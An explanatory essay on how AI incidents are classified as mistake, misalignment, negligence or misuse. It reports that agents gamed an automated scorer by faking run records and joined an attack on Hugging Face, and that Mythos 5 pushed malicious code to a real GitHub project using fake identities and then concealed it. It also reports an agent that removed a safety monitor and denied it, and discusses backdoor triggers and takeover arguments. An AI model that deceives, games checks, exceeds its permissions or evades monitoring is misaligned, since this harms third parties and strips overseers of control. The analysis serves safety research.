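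The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and reject any answer an agent had not earned, so they set out to fool the scorer. About 700 of them joined the attack that broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had not switched on the check they were worried about.

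No person intended the attack, so it would count as an accident under the 1991 definition. But the agents' own conduct looks much more deliberate. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they expected it to help with the cheating and were inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. This fits Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment, since the agents knowingly caused harm that their developer did not want.

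The agents also behaved as adversaries. At least a fifth of those whose records METR studied were interested in tampering with the records, and about 7 per cent succeeded in faking small parts of them. In every case METR saw, the agents said they aimed to trick the automated scorer, not people. However, human investigators use the same records, and METR could not rule out having missed more skilful fakes.

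Whether OpenAI was negligent depends on what it could have foreseen. California sued the company in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. According to METR, OpenAI has disclosed that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, and that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to the system through which the agents later communicated. These warning signs make it hard to argue that nobody could have expected agents to work together. A court would still have to decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen an attack on an outside company.

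METR's report cannot settle that question, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how effective the safeguards were and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it notes otherwise. The report is therefore much stronger evidence about what the agents did than about what OpenAI should have done.

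### The fake identities on GitHub

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem. It had asked several models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these ten were among the 43 runs that used the company's model Mythos 5.

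In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting real-world harm.

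The institute had deliberately left the internet on and Mythos 5's cyber safeguards off to see the most the model could do, but it had not told the model to deceive anyone. It had also set up some runs incorrectly, which made the task seem impossible within the rules. Mythos 5 sometimes broke the rules even when it had the instructions it needed, so the faulty set-up only partly explains the rule-breaking.

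UK AISI came close to calling its own conduct negligent. It had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Forkast reports that Anthropic paused all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days before the unauthorised activity began. Anthropic did not publish its findings until 30 July, so the pause doesn't show that the institute had been warned.

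### What Mythos 5 knew

Whether the attack on the GitHub project was a mistake or misalignment depends on whether Mythos 5 knew that it was attacking real people. During the run, it called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and their colleagues at the institute replayed the incident in a simulation to find out how much that belief mattered. The model relies on a written summary of its earlier work during long tasks, so the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

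With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. When the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would do real harm. The exception, Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested.

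The questions and the attacks took place in separate runs, so these results do not prove that Mythos 5 was considering the harm as it attacked. Its reasoning often did not mention harm. When it discussed whether the maintainer was real, it often used bad arguments. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers routinely use such assistants.

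The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated, and found none that the maintainer was real. If Mythos 5 had only been confused, some of its errors should have supported the opposite conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", which means reasoning towards a conclusion that lets it carry on. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) notes that the institute has not established whether this reasoning caused the attack or only justified one already under way.

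People do this too. A courier who takes care not to look inside a suspicious package shows what the law calls "wilful blindness", which courts often treat as equivalent to knowledge. By that standard, the attack would count as misalignment. It probably also counts under Google DeepMind's definition, which interprets "knowingly" broadly enough to include instinctive biases.

Some of Anthropic's own incidents are closer to mistakes. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that believes what its testers tell it is in a similar position to the power-grid agent in Google DeepMind's example. In one case,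 according to Forkast, 15 real systems downloaded a malicious package that Mythos 5 had uploaded.

Anthropic described the two sets of incidents differently. Forkast reports that it considered its July case closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that it called the deception on GitHub "a severe form of dishonesty". The facts support treating them differently, but a company has an interest in calling an incident an operational failure, since a wrong setting is easier to correct than a fault in its main product.

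### How the label changes the remedy

Each of these labels leads to a different remedy.

| Label | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The AI system lacked a fact or had a false one | Check that tasks are possible and that what testers tell the system is true |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly did what its developer did not want | Find out what in its training caused this, and change it |
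| Negligence | People failed to guard against a risk they should have foreseen | Make them liable, or set a standard of care |
| Structural risk | Many organisations follow the same unsafe practice | Agree rules for the whole field |
| Misuse | A malicious user gave the orders | None here, since there was no such user |

The institute's changes mostly fit the first and third rows. It is restricting internet access during tests, monitoring them live, and checking that models can solve each task by the intended route. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) adds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Drexler's sealed laboratory is based on the same principle. Under his plan, the institute could have tested a dangerous system, but it was at fault for doing so with internet access open.

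Containment works however the behaviour is classified, but only during the test. Customers want agents that can use the internet, so developers also have to deal with misalignment. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations that trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Monitoring a model's reasoning may also fail to detect a problem if the model has convinced itself that its targets are not real. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in the company's own incident for this reason.

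The case for calling the incidents structural is weaker, because a structural harm is one that changing a single actor's behavior would not have prevented, and the institute could have prevented its own incident by cutting the internet connection. The institute points out that evaluators commonly left the internet on and the safeguards off, which suggests a problem with the whole field and may explain why nobody cut the connection.

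What counts as negligence will also change as evidence builds up, so the same event could be close to a pure accident one year and reckless the next, even if the AI system had not changed. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that a newer OpenAI model attempted such attacks more often than two of its predecessors on a similar task. An evaluator who now left a model like this connected to the internet, with its safeguards off and nobody watching, could hardly claim to be surprised if it attempted an attack.

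### An AI trained to serve one faction

The people in the cases so far took risks but did not want the harm. A developer who does want harm, and hides that intent inside an AI system, is also hard to classify under either division.

Suppose a senior engineer trains a company's model to favour one political faction, without the knowledge of colleagues or customers. The model works normally for nearly everyone, but when it detects a secret phrase, or detects that it is working for an army or an election office, it starts passing information to the faction and sabotaging the faction's opponents.

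As with the secretly loyal robots that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, the label depends on whose intent counts. The engineer is causing harm deliberately, but to everyone else the system looks misaligned because it deceives its users and works against the company that built it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes "deliberately engineered misalignment" in its assessment of misalignment, and judges the risk to be low. This grouping makes practical sense because the company would have to look for the same signs of hidden disloyalty whether or not somebody had put it there on purpose. But a secret loyalty would probably be harder to find than misalignment that arose by itself, because its maker may know how the company tests its models and can design around the tests.

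For example, a trigger of ten random letters could be any of 26¹⁰, or about 140 trillion, strings. Testers who tried a billion of them at random would have about one chance in 140,000 of finding it. There is no reason to expect unplanned misalignment to depend on such an unlikely string. A broader trigger, such as working for an election office, would be easier to find, but testers would still have to think of it.

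Vetting customers and blocking harmful requests would not help much either, because the engineer is an insider. It would help more to require several people to approve any change to training, keep a record of the training data that no one person can alter, and let outside auditors examine both.

Someone might similarly hide instructions in a nanofactory, but inspectors could at least compare its instructions with the approved design. They couldn't do this for a large model's weights, because no such design exists.

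If the company discovered that its model was disloyal, the engineer could also blame the training. Misalignment can arise by accident, as the experiments on GPT-4o showed, and without good records investigators might be unable to prove that the engineer had caused it deliberately. The builder of a free-ranging replicator would not have this excuse. If the nanotechnologists were right that complex abilities do not arise by accident, anyone who found a replicator living outdoors would know that somebody had designed it to live there.

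## Whether preventing misalignment makes misuse easier

An engineer who wants to plant a secret loyalty in a model needs a reliable way to control what the model will try to do. Alignment researchers are trying to develop such methods to prevent misalignment, but their work could also make this kind of misuse easier. The nanotechnologists faced a simpler form of this problem when they replaced the replicator with the nanofactory.

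### A safer factory and more usable weapons

Early in 2004, Phoenix predicted arms races with weapons that would destroy things much faster than grey goo. He worried about them because they would be "much more controllable, hence easier to justify using" (quoted in the Kurzweil Library's *Worse Than Gray Goo*, 2004).

Because nobody could control goo, it was frightening as an accident but also a poor weapon. A government that released it could not aim it or call it back, and it might eat the country's own crops. Drexler wrote that June that systems that do not copy themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. This gave manufacturers a reason to choose the safer design, but the same efficiency would also help arms factories.

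A government might hesitate to make weapons with assemblers that could replicate uncontrollably on its own territory. A nanofactory would remove that reason to hesitate, so preventing accidents could make abuse easier. The danger of abuse would probably exist anyway, because armies had little use for grey goo and would have wanted controllable weapons regardless.

Phoenix and Treder (2003) thought a single design could deal with both accidents and abuse. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, they proposed a large, self-contained and centrally controlled manufacturing system, and wrote that a controlled nanofactory "would pose no inherent danger". Central control could stop a customer from making weapons, but it would not stop the people running the system. In an item about a report by Phoenix, Newswise warned that a country that built many advanced weapons could take over the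 world.

Trying to prevent accidents could also increase abuse indirectly, if fear of grey goo led to a ban and less scrupulous countries then sold weapons to terrorists. In April 2004, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed this as one of three ways grey goo might kill the reader, and The Kurzweil Library's *Killed by Goo!* (2004) reproduces the list. The center thought this scenario was more likely than tiny robots taking the reader apart, but less likely than American scientists and officials ridiculing the subject and failing to prepare for it.

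### The argument about general AI

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine the same problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every kind of intellectual work much better than people. They call an AGI aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. A misaligned AGI would probably try to take control from humanity, and would be powerful enough to succeed.
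2. An aligned AGI does what its operators want.
3. Some operators, now or later, will want to dominate or harm other people.
4. Operators can carry out such plans only if the AGI reliably does what they want.

If these premises are true, a developer who fails at alignment risks a takeover by the AGI, and a developer who succeeds gives the AGI's operator the same power to take over.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung build on the work of the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argued in 2023 that a fully aligned AI tries to carry out its operators' wishes, good or bad. A small group with a near-monopoly on such systems might then have far more power than any present technology provides.

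Friederich also thought the danger of misuse would last longer than the danger of misalignment, which would fall to almost nothing once researchers had learned how to align AGI and done it. Misuse would remain possible for as long as aligned AGI existed, because well-meaning operators may change or hand over control to worse ones. He tentatively suggested that democracies should aim for AGI that serves no particular person and resists anyone who tries to take it over, somewhat as a constitutional court is meant to. But people who worry about misalignment also fear an AGI that can resist its operators, and if nobody could correct it afterwards, its builders would have only one chance to get its values right.

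### Objections and replies

The premise about takeover relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all have a reason to seek power and resources, because these help with almost any goal. Sharadin objected that an extreme amount of power may serve a goal no better than a moderate amount, and that trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that seeking power would have few drawbacks for a system far more capable than people, and that the benefits depend on the system's goal. An AGI with the goal "have fun tonight" soon has all the resources it can use, but one with the goal "maximize pleasure" can always use more. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with such open-ended goals. An AGI that found a more direct route to its goal could still seek power as well, just as people who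 drink water to stay alive also look after their health in other ways.

Another objection is that an AGI might act on habits learned in training, each triggered by a particular situation, rather than consistently pursue one goal. One reply is that anything worth calling an AGI could plan, and a planner would notice that power is useful. Even a system that could not plan might have learned to seek power because doing so worked in training.

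They also offer an argument that does not depend on instrumental convergence. If superintelligent aliens with the power to enslave or annihilate humanity were on their way to Earth, people would be in danger even if nobody could predict what the aliens wanted. The comparison is useful, but it understates how much people know about AI systems. Developers choose a system's training data and can test its behaviour, although those tests become less reliable when the system can recognise them.

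Whether an aligned AGI does what its operators want depends on whom it is aligned with. An AGI that serves one group may harm everyone else, but one that gives weight to every being with a moral claim leaves nobody out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore reject the idea that alignment makes misuse possible by definition. This answers Friederich's argument from the definition, but nobody has shown how to make one system serve billions of people who disagree.

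Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned AGI might be safe enough not to seize control but too unreliable to carry out a dictator's plans. Or it might pose both dangers, by obeying a terrorist once and escaping control later.

How easily an AGI can be misused also depends on whether its goals change with its operators' goals. Suppose an AGI permanently adopts the aims of an elected government. A dictator who overthrew that government would find the AGI hard to use, but so would a new government elected to pursue different policies. If the AGI updates its goals to match those of whoever is in charge, both the dictator and the new elected government could use it.

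Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that misalignment and misuse involve a "context-dependent tradeoff" rather than a strict dilemma. Developers might find ways to reduce one risk without increasing the other, so researchers have to examine individual methods.

### When alignment is still worth it

A tradeoff does not mean the two risks cancel out. Let *a* be the chance that alignment succeeds, *m* the chance of a takeover if it fails, and *u* the chance of catastrophic misuse if it succeeds. Ignoring partial alignment, the total risk is

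(1 − *a*)*m* + *au*.

For example, suppose *m* is 30 per cent and *u* is 10 per cent. If better research raises *a* from 50 to 90 per cent, the risk from misuse rises from 5 to 9 per cent, but the risk of takeover falls from 15 to 3 per cent. The total falls from 20 to 12 per cent. Alignment research reduces the total whenever *u* is smaller than *m*.

Friederich's point about time matters here because *u* grows for as long as the aligned AGI exists. If the chance of catastrophic misuse were 1 per cent a year, *u* would pass 30 per cent in the 36th year. On these invented figures, alignment would eventually do more harm than good unless people used the intervening years to make misuse less likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise do not recommend giving up on alignment, even if it inevitably makes misuse easier. They want researchers to look for alignment methods that better balance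 the risks of misalignment and misuse.

### Which methods could help a wrongdoer

The table summarises how some approaches to AI safety might affect misuse, according to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung.

| Method | How it works | Plausible effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | People or another AI model rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common | Increases it, because the same training can instil harmful aims |
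| Representation engineering | Developers change a model's internal activity to make it, say, more honest | Increases it, because they can also make the model less honest |
| Corrigibility | Developers design a system so that people can correct its goals | Increases it, because a new owner can also change the goals |
| Robustness | Developers keep a system's behaviour stable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs | May reduce it, by making jailbreaks harder |
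| AI control | Developers restrict and monitor a system that may be misaligned | May reduce it, especially if they also track who uses the system |

Companies commonly use feedback to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Training for harmlessness helps prevent misuse, but helpfulness and honesty also make a model more useful to a poisoner. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model with little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous, even without training in harmlessness. They also quote the developers of constitutional AI, in which an AI model supplies the feedback, who admitted that their method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

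The "toxic persona" feature that OpenAI's researchers found in GPT-4o illustrates the problem with representation engineering. Someone with access to a model's internal activity could use such a feature to suppress misalignment or to cause it.

The danger each method adds therefore depends partly on who can use it. Anyone who can send messages to a model can try to jailbreak it. Fine-tuning requires the developer to offer that service or publish the weights, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity. Publishing the weights lets anyone use all three methods.

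Making AI systems less independent may also involve a tradeoff, because a system that does not pursue goals by itself is less likely to take over but will not deliberately resist a criminal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that an AGI with the goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it.

These judgements come from reasoning about what the methods can do, and nobody has measured how much more catastrophic misuse each one would cause. The argument about helpfulness also applies to nearly anything that makes AI useful. A company with no interest in safety would still train its model to follow instructions because customers want that, so it seems wrong to blame alignment research for all of the added risk. The argument is stronger for methods that give fine control over a model's goals, since a wrongdoer needs that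 control to turn a model against other people.

### Training a model to refuse

An aligned AI can still refuse instructions. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful ones, and the model is aligned with them when it refuses as they intended. Under Google DeepMind's definition, a user who misuses a model acts against the developer's intent. Better alignment with a responsible developer should therefore make misuse by users harder.

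OpenAI takes this approach in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can exercise judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The foundation of the revised Spec is faithfulness to human intent, and its other four values are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

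OpenAI sets limits on that faithfulness. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the company writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers, meaning people who build products with the models, can direct a model within those boundaries, and users can direct it within the limits that remain. Most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) says the Spec keeps firm limits only where people need protection.

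OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives examples of how this order of authority works. If a user asks for help making a bomb, a hard rule overrides the request. If a user asks the model to make fun of them, the request normally overrides a default against abuse. A user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without first having to justify the business. The model is therefore supposed to refuse some requests, but not every request it might consider bad for the world.

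OpenAI explains this restraint by saying that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. It keeps this position in the October version, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where it warns that a model undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment" for a person's. OpenAI seems to accept that its models will help with some things they might have been right to refuse, because it does not want them to overrule people.

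One rule in the new Spec could reduce both misalignment and misuse. A model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. A model that followed this rule would be less likely to excuse an attack as Mythos 5 did, and an attacker would find it harder to fool the model by describing a real attack as an exercise. The attacker might still try to exploit the exception.

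OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Refusals are also unreliable when someone tries to get around them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that many jailbreaks work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness, and that a little further fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse.

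### Who sets the boundaries

Even perfect refusal training would not protect the public from whoever does the training. Mowshowitz points out that the Spec, which OpenAI writes, remains the only source of "root-level" instructions, the highest kind. Getting better at making a model follow the Spec would also make OpenAI better at making a model follow a worse set of rules.

According to Mowshowitz, the Spec's new list of risks covers manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers, but does not mention harmful instructions from OpenAI. The old list had separate entries for misaligned goals and execution errors, which the new one combines as failures of the model. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate, much as Google DeepMind distinguishes misalignment from mistakes.

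OpenAI does restrict itself in some ways. It promises never to use hidden instructions to deliberately make answers less objective in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Any employee can propose changes to the Spec, people from many departments approve them, and the public can read the result. Under the October version, models should also report evidence that someone has compromised human oversight. These measures would make it harder for one executive to change the rules unnoticed, but they depend on the company following its own procedures and training its models on the published rules.

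Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that relying on designers' goodwill is unstable, partly because a government or a dictator could coerce them. They recommend that safety evaluations consider misuse by designers and by people who steal a model, as well as by ordinary users. They also want companies to disclose enough about training for outsiders to see whose interests a model serves.

They are more optimistic about laws and institutions than about technical methods, because a good rule can often reduce both dangers. Slowing a race between companies would give developers more time for alignment and make them less likely to neglect protections against misuse. Independent risk assessments and clear liability could also help with both. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge, because it makes misuse easier but also lets independent researchers study alignment.

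### Judging a request

Open Philanthropy describes the products of atomically precise manufacturing as objects "defined by data files". A nanofactory would process a file for a weapon in the same way as a file for a surgical instrument. Its owners could give it a list of forbidden designs, but a customer might order a weapon as a set of harmless-looking parts, and someone outside the machine would have to work out what the parts were for.

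An AI model can do some of that work itself. It can ask why a customer wants the parts, or notice that several requests that look innocent separately would together help someone build a weapon. Its judgement may be poor, and a clever liar may deceive it, but anyone who stole the model would still have to get past its refusals or train them away.

The ability to refuse orders also makes misalignment possible. A system that can refuse a criminal's order might also refuse its owner's order to shut down. OpenAI tries to prevent this by asking its models to refuse dangerous requests while supporting people's attempts to correct them or switch them off. If this training succeeds, the model will refuse to help a user build a bomb but will not resist a company that wants to change its rules, whatever the company's reasons. A nanofactory would build a weapon for a thief, but it would not resist its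 owner's attempt to switch it off.
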